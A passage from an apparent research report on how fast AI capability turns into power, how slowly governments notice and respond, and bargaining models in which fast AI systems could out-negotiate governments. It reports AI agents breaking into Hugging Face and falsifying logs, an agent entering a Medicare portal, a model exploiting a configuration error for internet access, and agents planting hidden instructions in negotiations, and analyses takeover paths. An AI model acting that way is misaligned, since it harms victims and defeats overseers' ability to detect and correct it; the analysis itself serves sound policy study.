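These delays slow the shift in power only if they differ between users. If everyone takes two years to put a new model to use, power starts to rise two years later but then rises just as fast. If users instead adopt at times spread evenly over three years, and power depends on all of them together, then with a k of 1 power takes about 2.4 years to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, instead of 3.5 months.

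Slow adoption therefore protects most when power depends on a whole economy, as it might in a long war between two states. It protects less against a developer, whose own staff can use a model months before anyone else. It may also protect little in cybersecurity, where disclosed vulnerabilities rose sharply within months of Mythos's first use. AI systems with goals of their own would not have to wait for firms to adopt them. They would still need computing capacity, but the systems that broke into Hugging Face show that they might look for it without permission.

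Delays can make power jump even when it responds gradually to capability. Suppose k is only 0.1, and a chip shortage or safety restriction keeps a side from using any new capability for a year. If the delay then ends overnight, the side gains 15 index points of usable capability at once, which can raise its power by as much as 36 percentage points. Eight months of unused growth would be enough to reach Powell's 25-point threshold.

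A decision that outsiders never see can end such restrictions. A government could take over commercial data centres in an emergency, and a developer could switch off the filters that limit what its model does. A cheaper model such as GPT-6.2 Sol can have a similar effect, because the same budget pays for more work. A rival that judged the other side's power by the capability it was currently using would miss this unused capability.

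## How long do governments take to notice, decide and agree?

If capability can turn into power within months, it matters a lot how quickly the declining side can respond. A government's response time has up to four parts: noticing the change, choosing a response, winning the consent of anyone who could block it, and carrying it out. Some governments have done all of this in weeks, while others have needed more than a decade.

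### Laws, treaties and a crisis

The dates used for the table are in official records. "Agreeing" runs until the law or treaty entered into force, and "carrying out" runs until the main obligations were complete or enforceable.

| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Agreeing | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis | about a month | 6 days | 6 days | 23 days |
| New START | no delay | 10 weeks | 22 months | 7 years |
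| EU AI Act | hard to date | 14 months | 39 months | 2 years |
| INF Treaty | over 3 years, including the decision | | 8.5 years | 3 years |

In 1962 the United States was slow to notice Soviet missiles in Cuba but quick to decide on a response and reach an agreement. On 19 September American intelligence analysts judged such a deployment unlikely, although the first missiles were probably already there. A spy plane photographed them on 14 October. President Kennedy learned of this on 16 October and on 22 October announced a naval blockade, which took effect two days later. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November. Only two leaders had to agree, and neither needed a legislature's approval.

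New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026. Both governments had known for fifteen years that the treaty it replaced would expire on 5 December 2009, so they did not need time to notice the problem. On 1 April 2009, ten weeks after Obama took office, he and President Medvedev agreed to negotiate a successor, which they signed a year later. Ratification took another ten months, and the new treaty took effect fourteen months after the old one expired.

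The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union began deploying new missiles of this kind in 1976, and in December 1979 NATO responded by deciding to station American missiles in Europe and offer talks at the same time. When formal talks opened in November 1981, the United States proposed that both sides give up these weapons entirely. Soviet negotiators later walked out for more than a year, and the treaty signed six years after the talks opened did much the same as the original American proposal. The delay came mainly from what each leadership was willing to accept, so faster drafting would have saved little time.

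The European Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, and the European Parliament added rules for such models to its version in June 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission has been able to fine those developers only since 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act.

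### Two incidents in 2026

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Case | Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
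| Hugging Face | 11 July | The intrusion begins | 0 |
| | 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| | 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| | 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 46 |
| | by 11 September | A US senator opens an inquiry | up to 62 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| | 10 September | The Australian government receives notice | 84 |
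| | 6 October | A hearing takes place | 110 |

The first nine days of the Hugging Face case depended on two companies. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's discovery that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. The government took longer to react. Senator Josh Hawley opened the inquiry reported in Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) about two months after the intrusion. In late September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed a wider inquiry into AI companies. That inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so it cannot have been a response to the disclosure.

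In the Australian case, 84 of the 110 days passed before the government knew about the access. It isn't clear from these dates whether OpenAI found the access late or reported it late. Better monitoring would help with late discovery, and a legal duty to report would help with late reporting. The government heard about the Medicare portal eight weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion became public, although the Medicare access had happened first.

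An inquiry or a hearing only collects evidence for a decision that may come much later or never. The two cases therefore show more about how long governments take to notice than about how long they take to respond.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China want a way to tell each other about incidents like these. In September 2026 their officials held the first AI dialogue within the countries' regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and another round of talks by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. The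 quoted passages don't define an incident or name the offices that would handle one.

Time was very short in September, a person involved in the Chinese negotiations explained in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The same article lists what the November talks would need to settle:

- which incidents each side has to report, and how soon
- what information they should share
- what happens if one side fails to report.

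The technology policy specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. A hotline that works in minutes is of little use if one government learns about the incident 84 days late, as in the Medicare case.

Delay could also make an accident look like an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered the intrusion.

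Progress since September has been slow. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had already announced this agreement in September. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

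Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. It is not clear what that meeting produced, or whether the channel works yet.

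The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a useful comparison. During the Cuban missile crisis, some messages between the leaders took about half a day to arrive. The two governments signed an agreement for a direct line on 20 June 1963, almost eight months after the crisis ended, and the line opened 71 days later. The agreement specified the cable route and equipment, so engineers knew what to build. At the same speed, the AI channel would have opened on 5 December 2026, but in September the two governments involved had not settled what it was for.

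Governments also move slowly on issues other than AI, even farm goods and tariffs. At a summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a Board of Trade, which is considering tariff cuts on about $30 billion of non-strategic imports in each direction. The board took six months to hold its first meeting, which took place by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that the board's agriculture group first met ten days later.

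The United States moved much faster when it acted alone. On 16 November it tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the summit. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written it as an interim Commerce Department rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Those three days don't include the time it took to decide. A week earlier, Bessent had complained about delays at the Commerce Department in restricting chip exports.

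### How much AI progress fits into these delays?

To make the cases easier to compare, the table divides each delay by two measures of AI progress. The first is a four-month doubling time for time horizons, which lies between METR's two estimates for recent years. The second is 55 days, the median interval between record-setting models on Epoch's index. The last column uses the earlier example in which the rising side's power grows from one third to 0.70 in a year. For the older cases, the table shows how much would change during a process of the same length at today's pace.

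| Process | Length | Doublings | Record-setting models | Rise in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rule, announcement to effect | 3 days | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 points |
| Cuba, photographs to blockade | 10 days | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 point |
| AI channel, announcement to the next planned talks | 63 days | 0.5 | 1.1 | 6 points |
| Medicare portal, access to hearing | 110 days | 0.9 | 2 | 11 points |
| Board of Trade, agreement to first meeting | 6 months | 1.5 | 3.3 | 18 points |
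| New START, decision to negotiate to entry into force | 22 months | 5.5 | 12 | all 37 points |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 10 | 22 | all 37 points |
| EU AI Act, proposal to fines for general-purpose models | 63 months | 16 | 35 | all 37 points |
| INF Treaty, formal talks to entry into force | 78 months | 20 | 43 | all 37 points |

The number of doublings in one bargaining period depends far more on which process a government uses than on which estimate of AI progress we choose. New START covers between 5 and 8 doublings, depending on which of METR's two estimates we use, while the longest process in the table takes almost 800 times as long as the shortest.

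Suppose a model's time horizon is 17 hours when two governments start negotiating. If they take as long as New START did, the horizon will have reached about 800 hours, or twenty working weeks, when their treaty enters into force. Over a process as long as the INF Treaty's, the same trend would multiply the horizon by more than 700,000. This suggests that negotiators might not be able to describe at the start what their treaty would have to cover at the end, though the figure isn't usable as a forecast.

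In the one-year example, the rising side needs almost nine months to gain enough power to meet Powell's one-period test. Every process in the table up to the Board of Trade takes less time than that, and every law and treaty takes more. So if we set the period equal to the response time, the test predicts war when the declining side needs a new law or treaty to respond, but not when it can respond by order, even though AI progress is the same in both cases.

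### Do slow governments start preventive wars?

Levy argues that a rapid shift in power makes preventive war more likely because it leaves the declining side fewer alternatives. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, he adds that the less time a state has to strengthen itself or find allies, the more the situation resembles pre-emption and the stronger the incentive to use force. In *Preventive War*, he argues that leaders who don't know how far a rival will rise treat a fast rise as a sign that it will go a long way.

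The events of November 2026 fit part of this argument. The United States put a restriction on China into effect in three days, while the incident channel still lacked basic definitions two months after it was announced. If coercion takes days and agreement takes months or years, the time for peaceful options runs out first in a fast shift.

But a government also has to notice the shift in time to attack. Suppose the declining side doesn't foresee its rival's rise, and attacks only after noticing it, deciding and preparing its forces. Suppose also that once it notices the rise, it knows how the rest will go. The multi-period test then gives the latest time at which war is still certain. The table uses the usual cost of war and discount rate.

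| Rise in the rival's power | Length of the rise | Latest time at which the test predicts war |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 to 0.70 | 1 year | 3 months |
| 1/3 to 0.70 | 2 years | 5 months |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1 year | 8 months |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 2 years | 16 months |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 5 years | 3 years |

Under the assumptions in the first row, a government that noticed the rise after 84 days would have about eleven days left to decide and attack. Kennedy went from seeing the evidence to enforcing a blockade in eight days, so acting within eleven is just possible. A government that had to pass a law or persuade its allies first would almost certainly miss the date. It would then be more likely to give way, and the rising side could gain power unopposed.

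A faster rise therefore gives the declining side more reason to fight but less time to act. If a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes one year instead of five, the value of the multi-period test increases from 0.63 to 0.76, but the time available to act falls from three years to eight months.

Which effect is stronger depends on when the declining side learns of the rise. If it sees the rise coming but knows it will be slow to act later, it may start a preventive war while it still can. If it notices only once the rise is well under way, it will more often do nothing and let the other side gain unopposed.

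The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from getting nuclear weapons, and Levy mentions both as cases in which a declining state held back. In the Soviet case, this was probably partly because American officials were slow to notice how close the bomb was. In mid-1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. In the Chinese case, American officials had enough time to act. They had followed the programme for years and discussed attacking it, but about a month before China's first test in October 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike.

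The best-known case of an unopposed gain is Germany's occupation of the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936. French commanders had no force ready for a quick, limited response, so slow preparation may partly explain the lack of opposition. Levy gives other reasons. British leaders thought Germany's advantage would be temporary, and the political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that Britain and France feared the political consequences of a preventive war even if they won it.

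Levy also observes that leaders face the political consequences of a war they start now, but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. A government that seems slow to decide may therefore have decided to wait. Levy cites the historian Alfred Vagts, who thought that alliances rarely manage to wage preventive wars because such wars usually need one dominant power. A coalition of governments that was losing power to AI might therefore be less likely to attack than a single state in the same position.

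### When governments act in days

Governments can respond quickly to AI developers too. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, ten days after a leak exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. That delay was less than a tenth of the current doubling time. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it four weeks later, after making changes.

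Both the Italian order and the American chip rule relied on powers that legislators had already delegated. The Italian authority used the EU's data protection law, which had applied since 2018. American officials had broad powers over exports under a 2018 act of Congress. Governments can therefore act faster under an existing law than the time needed to pass it would suggest. The EU took more than five years to go from a proposal to fines for developers of general-purpose models, but the Commission does not need to repeat that process each time a developer breaks the rules.

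Governments can delegate much more than the power to impose fines. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. Advance authority like this makes an unopposed gain less likely, but also makes it easier to start a war by mistake.

Rivals can sometimes agree quickly too. New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021, 16 days after Joe Biden became president. The United States and Russia extended the treaty by five years with two days to spare. They could do so because the text and inspection rules already existed and the treaty allowed an extension without a new US Senate vote. The United States and China have no comparable text on AI.

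## What changes if AI systems act and negotiate faster than governments?

Suppose a government needs a month to answer each proposal and an AI system needs an hour. They can complete about twelve exchanges of offers a year. That number would barely change if the AI system answered in a second, because each exchange has to wait for the government. But the AI system can still take actions that don't require an agreement. At one action an hour, it could act about 730 times between two replies from the government.

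The effect of acting faster depends on how far the actions shift power. With the usual cost of war, power has to jump by about 25 percentage points to meet Powell's one-period test. An AI system that acts once an hour would need to gain an average of 0.034 points per action to reach that total within the month. Breaking into computers might allow such a pace, but building a data centre would not. Acting faster makes no difference to the multi-period test if it leaves the path of power unchanged.

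The fast side could be an AI system with its own goals, a developer that uses AI to plan and negotiate, or a state that lets AI systems negotiate for it. The slow side is a government whose decisions still go through people.

### How faster counteroffers could win nearly everything

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of haggling in 1982, and *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains it. Two players divide something of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts or refuses and makes a counteroffer after a delay. They can go on forever, but each player values a share less the later it comes. Rubinstein proved that, under fairly general conditions, rational players have only one way to play this game. The first offer is just good enough to accept, so they agree at once, and delay affects the split only as a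 threat.

In the survey's version, both players take equally long to make a counteroffer. The version with unequal delays is a new calculation from the same equations. Suppose the fast side needs a years to make a counteroffer, the slow side needs b years, and both discount at the yearly rate r. Let x be the fast side's share when it makes the offer, and y the slow side's share when it makes the offer.

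1. If the slow side refuses an offer, it can get y after b years, which is worth exp(−rb)y now. The fast side offers exactly that and keeps x = 1 − exp(−rb)y.
2. If the fast side refuses, it can get x after a years. By the same reasoning, the slow side keeps y = 1 − exp(−ra)x when it makes the offer.
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives x = [1 − exp(−rb)]/[1 − exp(−r(a + b))].

When the delays are short, this is very close to

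x = b/(a + b)

The fast side's share is the slow side's delay divided by the sum of the two delays. A side that needs an hour therefore gets 730/731, or 99.9 percent, against one that needs a month (730 hours). Only the ratio of the delays matters, so a side that needs a minute also gets about 99.9 percent against one that needs twelve hours.

The discount rate drops out of the formula because both sides share it. Binmore and colleagues show that a more patient player gets a larger share, and if the rates differ, each side's delay has to be multiplied by its own rate. If the AI system expects its developer to replace it after six months on average, and cares about nothing after that, it would still get about 94 percent. Its advantage would disappear only if it discounted the future 730 times as heavily as the government does.

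In another version of Rubinstein's model, a player loses a fixed amount for each day of delay instead of a percentage of its share. The player that loses less by refusing an offer then gets practically everything. If both sides lose the same amount per day, a side that needs 29 days to make a counteroffer would get almost the whole prize when bargaining with one that needs 30.

These results can fail when small details of the model change. Suppose the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and each round of delay reduces its value by less than 1 percent. Binmore and colleagues show that any division can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by deviating alone. At the usual discount rate, a month's delay reduces a deal's value by only about a third of 1 percent. The model therefore no longer favours the fast side if the terms can change only in steps of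 1 percent of the total. The survey describes steps this coarse as unusual. Adding a third player also removes the model's single prediction, so talks between two governments and a developer could end in almost any split.

### If saying yes takes time too

Rubinstein's players can accept an offer instantly, and only a counteroffer takes time. Many governments need months to approve a deal, even one they like, and this can reverse the result. Suppose the AI system accepts a good offer at once and needs an hour for a counteroffer, while the government needs a month for a counteroffer and some shorter or equal time to say yes. Repeating the three steps gives the fast side a share of

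(b − time the slow side needs to say yes)/(a + b)

| Time the government needs to say yes | AI system's share |
|---|---|
| none | 99.9% |
| 1 week | 77% |
| 2 weeks | 54% |
| 3 weeks | 31% |
| 1 month | about 0 |

If a government takes a month to reply to any offer and an AI system replies immediately, the government has almost all the bargaining power. It loses no extra time by refusing an offer, because the AI system will immediately accept a reasonable counteroffer. If the AI system refuses an offer, it has to wait another month for an answer.

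Which row applies depends on what happens until the government responds. If a developer may release a model unless the government objects, it can do so immediately, which puts it in the top row. If the developer needs a licence first, it has to wait, and the delay benefits the government. That case is close to the bottom row, as is a treaty that needs a legislature's consent.

### Refusing, fighting and delegating

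Even in the top row, the government might refuse. In the running example, the bargaining surplus is worth five years of benefits, so a 1/731 share is worth about two and a half days of benefits. But the model predicts that the government would accept this share, because a counteroffer would bring it no more.

People in experiments often don't bargain as the theory predicts. In the studies Heggedal and McKay review in *Discounting in finite time bargaining experiments*, an even split was the most common result, and subjects sometimes rejected offers of less than half. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave the players unequal discount factors, which affect the game in the same way as unequal delays. Fairness, learning and rational calculation all influenced the outcome, and a tendency to refuse unfair offers helped explain how much the players adjusted. Governments may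 be more calculating than laboratory subjects, but they also have more reason to refuse an unfair offer if other rivals are watching.

The slow side can also fight. Powell (1996) adds this option to Rubinstein's game by letting each player try to impose a settlement instead of accepting an offer or making a counteroffer. Binmore and colleagues give the general rule that an outside option changes the deal only if it is worth more to a player than bargaining would bring. That player then gets exactly the value of its option, and the other gets the rest.

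If war would destroy a fifth of the total in a dispute between two equally strong sides, each expects 40 percent from war. If they are equally fast, they divide the total evenly. If one is 730 times as fast, haggling alone would leave the slow side with almost nothing, but the slow side can fight, so it gets 40 percent and the fast side gets 60. The fast side therefore gains 10 percent of the total from its speed, instead of the nearly 50 percent it would gain if the slow side couldn't fight. A slow side that also needs months to prepare for war has less protection, because its odds of winning may get worse in the meantime.

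The rule assumes that a player who wants to leave the talks must first hear the other side's latest offer, which gives the other side a last chance to keep the talks going. Binmore and colleagues also describe work by Avner Shaked on markets where traders close deals quickly by telephone. There, a player can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, so it can threaten that the offer is final. The opponent believes this threat in some equilibria but not in others, so the model no longer predicts a single outcome. Talks with an AI system that can act within seconds of a refusal would resemble the telephone market more than a face-to-face meeting.

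Being able to respond quickly may also make delay more revealing. *Strategic delay in bargaining* (1992) models two bargainers with private information who both begin by making no offer. As the silence continues, each becomes more pessimistic about what a deal could bring, since a side with more to gain would have made an offer sooner. A delay reveals less about a government that always takes a month than about an AI system that could have answered in an hour.

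Finally, a government could let its own AI system make counteroffers. If both sides then answered within an hour, the formula would give them equal shares. But the government would have to decide in advance what its system may accept, and if final approval still took a month, each deal would have to wait.

### Why a smaller shift could then cause war

The division of the surplus also affects whether the sides fight at all. Krainin's Proposition 5 covers the case in which the rising side makes every offer. It always offers just enough to prevent a war, so the declining side gets none of the surplus. Meeting the start condition is then enough to cause a war that the sides could otherwise have avoided:

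δp′ − p > (1 − δ)d/(1 − d) In Krainin's example, p has to grow by only about 7 percent a year. With the usual values, Powell's one-period test requires 82 percent.

Binmore and colleagues leave out games in which one side makes all the offers, because such games give that side all the bargaining power. But a side that can make counteroffers 730 times as fast gets nearly all the bargaining power without any special right to propose. Neither source connects this result to Proposition 5, so the connection is this report's inference.

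Suppose that after the shift the rising side gets a fraction s of the surplus in every period. The condition for war becomes

δp′ − p > (1 − δs)d/(1 − d)

This is Powell's test when s is 0 and the condition in Proposition 5 when s is 1. The table uses a starting power of one third and the usual cost of war and discount rate.

| Speed of the rising side's counteroffers | Its share of the surplus | Growth in p within a year that causes war |
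|---|---|---|
| 730 times slower than its opponent's | 0.1% | 82% |
| the same | 50% | 45% |
| 9 times faster | 90% | 15% |
| 730 times faster | 99.9% | 7% |

Most of the danger is already present when a rising AI system is nine times faster than a government, so it would not have to be thousands of times faster to matter. Speed on the declining side reduces the danger, because a government that was losing power but could negotiate faster than its opponent would keep more of the surplus after the shift and so have less reason to fight before it. But when AI systems with their own goals face humans, the AI systems would probably be both the rising side and the faster one.

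The weakest assumption in this inference is that the slower side can accept an offer quickly. If the government needs as long to approve an offer as to make one, the surplus goes to the government instead, and the threshold returns to about 82 percent. The threshold would also rise if the government could credibly refuse unfair offers or delegate its replies.

The table also assumes that the sides first set aside what each could get by fighting, then divide the rest according to their speeds. If fighting is instead an outside option, as in Binmore and colleagues' rule, the effect of speed depends on where the rising side starts. If it starts with a power of one third, the declining side's war value is more than half the total, so the declining side gets that value and no surplus, whether or not the rising side is faster. Even equally fast sides then fight over a 7 percent rise. If the sides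 start out equally strong, speed matters a great deal. Equally fast sides fight only if the rising side's power passes 0.78 within the year, but 0.53 is enough if the rising side is much faster.

### Races to commit first

In Rubinstein's game, nothing binds a player to an offer it has made. If one player could commit to never accepting less than a certain share, its opponent could do no better than take the rest. The economist Thomas Schelling described bargaining as a "struggle to establish commitments to favorable bargaining positions". He also gave many examples of how hard it is to make such commitments binding, which is why Binmore and colleagues doubt that players can often make them.

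AI systems might find it easier to commit to a demand, for instance by changing their own code or handing the decision to a successor they have trained to hold out. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents who expect others to give way to a prior commitment have a reason to commit as early as possible, before they have thought it through. Two such agents may then commit to incompatible demands and end up in a conflict neither wanted. Fast systems could do this before any human knew a negotiation had begun.

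Older bargaining theory already covers part of this problem. In John Nash's demand game, two players name final demands at the same moment. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both keep the status quo. Any efficient division can be an equilibrium, but so can some outcomes in which the talks fail. In a model by Vincent Crawford, players can back down from a commitment, but they don't know the penalty for doing so when they make their demands. Talks can still end in deadlock, and a larger penalty doesn't necessarily make deadlock less likely.

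DiGiovanni's 2026 model gives AI systems more choice than this. They might bargain over computing capacity, payment for their work, or the design of a successor they train together. Each system commits to a procedure that can respond to its opponent's procedure. For example, a system could demand everything from an opponent that it can prove would give in, but insist on half from anyone else and fight if it got less. A procedure could also check whether the opponent had committed to a fixed demand without first looking at the procedure it faced. Committing first would then bring little benefit, because the other system could refuse to reward it.

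In July 2026 DiGiovanni clarified that the bargaining phase starts at a time T that depends on when the systems choose their procedures and verify each other's, so T need not be an outside deadline. If we apply the model to an AI system and a government, whichever side takes longer to verify the other's procedure determines T. An AI system may need a minute to choose its procedure, but if the government needs a month to check it, T is at least a month away.

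During that month, the AI system could make further commitments, but each can influence the government only if the government learns of it before fixing its own position. If the government hears too late, it may already have passed a law that conflicts with the commitment. Committing first therefore isn't enough to win, and a large difference in speed could lead to a clash that better communication would have prevented.

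A side can also benefit from not learning what the other has committed to. In DiGiovanni's example, one system wants to use a sophisticated procedure but can't yet commit to it. Its opponent could exploit the delay by committing to a high demand. The first system may therefore stop receiving information about the opponent's commitments, so that a threat cannot influence it. This is risky because the opponent may do the same. A legislature that has passed a law and won't meet again for months is in a similar position without having planned it. An AI system that understood this would gain little by threatening the legislature in the meantime.

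A commenter on DiGiovanni's post suggested making clashes less destructive. Suppose two systems each commit to getting 51 percent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. Both would end up with 47 percent, so the clash would destroy 6 percent of the total instead of all of it. The rule works much less well when the systems demand more. If each demands 60 percent, both end up with 20 percent, and the clash destroys 60 percent of the total.

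DiGiovanni's model leaves out reputations and the choices of human developers. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. These assumptions are less realistic for a government than for two AI systems, because most officials could not verify what an AI system had committed to do. The model does not assume that the systems will reach an equilibrium, so it allows for the incompatible commitments that worry Kokotajlo.

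### Evidence from trading and simulated markets

Financial markets provide the longest record of machines competing at speeds people cannot match. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) used exchange data recorded to the millisecond to compare a futures contract traded in Chicago with a fund traded in New York. Both follow the S&P 500 index of American shares, so their prices should move together. When one price moved first, a fast trader could buy the cheaper of the two and sell the other for a nearly certain profit.

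In 2005 the typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds. By 2011 it lasted 7, but the typical profit from a gap was about the same. Traders had become roughly fourteen times as fast, which just raised the speed needed to win that profit. This fits the bargaining formula in one respect, because only speed relative to rivals mattered.

The traders were racing to take the same opportunity, not negotiating with each other, and the winner got all of it even with a lead too small for a human to notice. That is closer to a race for unguarded computing capacity than to talks between an AI system and a government. But in Rubinstein's bargaining game, a side that is slightly faster gets only slightly more than half.

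Budish and colleagues argue that the cause is the market's design, which handles orders one at a time as they arrive. They propose holding an auction every tenth of a second and treating all the orders since the last auction as simultaneous. A trader who is one millisecond faster than the others would then benefit only if news arrived in the last millisecond of each 100-millisecond interval. In effect, the exchange would set a fixed bargaining period for everyone.

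Experiments with language models point to a different advantage for the fast side. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which some AI agents shopped for customers and others answered for businesses. The shopping agents tended to take the first proposal without comparing it with later ones, so a quick response gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as better quality did. This came from a bias in the shopping agents, since waiting for more offers would have served their customers better. Developers might be able to train this bias away, and the models in the study are now more than a year old.

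Most other experiments with negotiating agents concern the agents' behavior rather than their speed. In a 2025 competition run by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, people wrote instructions for AI agents that held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents generally did better, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some agents also tried to hide instructions in the text their opponents would read. A government that delegated its replies to AI agents would be open to this kind of attack.

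Neither the trading data nor the simulations include coercion. A slow trader misses a profit and a careless shopping agent pays too much, but a faster rival cannot attack either while they decide. The exchange enforces every trade, and a customer who dislikes all the offers can leave. Abbink, Dong and Huang's laboratory game did include preventive war, but both players moved through the same two stages. An experiment on how speed affects coercion would have to give one player several moves for each of its opponent's and let that player use them to improve its odds in a fight.

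## Can response times be shortened, or growth slowed to fit them?

A declining side that needs years to respond could try to respond faster, or persuade the rising side to grow more slowly. In the models, either remedy works only if it changes at least one input to the multi-period test: the rising side's power at each later date, how heavily the sides discount that date, or how much war would destroy. In the running example, where the rising side's power grows from one third to 0.70 in a year, the test stops predicting war only if that growth takes more than about four and a half years instead.

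### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux models two rounds of bargaining between a rising state and another state. In the basic version, they divide only a territory, and if they value both rounds almost equally, war is certain once the rising state's power more than doubles between rounds. In the second version, they also divide military resources, which are worth nothing in themselves but determine who would win a war in the next round. War never happens in this version, however large or fast the shift in power would have been, because the rising state can give up enough resources now to limit what it can demand later.

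One of his examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States was building a fleet that would soon have overtaken Britain's, and the treaty limited the navies of five powers. It required destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

A limit like this would benefit both sides in the running example. If the rising side stopped at a power of 0.60 instead of 0.70, it could keep benefits worth about 11.5 years of income, compared with 6.7 if there were a war today.

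Chadefaux also explains when such deals fail. States can't hand over knowledge, training or morale, although he thinks this matters less than it seems, because these win wars only in combination with material resources. Even if a state can't make its researchers forget an algorithm, it can limit the number of chips they run it on. Deals can also fail when a capability comes in large units, such as a first nuclear weapon, because any concession may be either too small to reassure the declining state or so large that it endangers the rising state instead.

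Another difficulty arises when the same thing provides both benefits and power, as computing capacity would for AI systems with their own goals. The rising side then has to give up something it wants now in return for gains later. Chadefaux finds that war can follow if the rising side is less patient than the declining side and small changes in what each side holds cause large changes in power. An AI system that expected its developer to replace it within months would have little reason to accept slower growth now for a larger share later.

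Third parties are probably the biggest obstacle to slowing AI growth. A state that weakens itself to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Slowing the rise of AI systems by three and a half years would use up that lead several times over, unless China slowed down too.

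Domestic politics can also prevent a deal or undo it. In 1930 an assassin tried to kill the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had angered the army and right-wing politicians by accepting another naval agreement. Even if a leader can make a concession, a successor may reverse it.

In *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* (Powell 2013), the rising side is a government that chooses how fast its power grows. In each period it decides how much to offer an armed opposition and how quickly to disarm it, and the opposition can accept or fight. If the economy would gain little from the government alone controlling the use of force, the government buys off the opposition and disarms it "as fast as is peacefully possible". If the economy would gain a lot, the government tries to win militarily.

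A rising side can therefore have a selfish reason to slow down. But in Powell's peaceful case, the opposition still disappears, though without a war. Similarly, AI systems with their own goals might grow just slowly enough that humans never find it worthwhile to fight, and humans would still eventually lose control.

### How much time did the 2026 pauses add?

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

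The same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower growth in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Anthropic has also started waiting 14 days after it trains a model before using it to research the capabilities of the next one. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, to stop a model from developing its own successor without human involvement.

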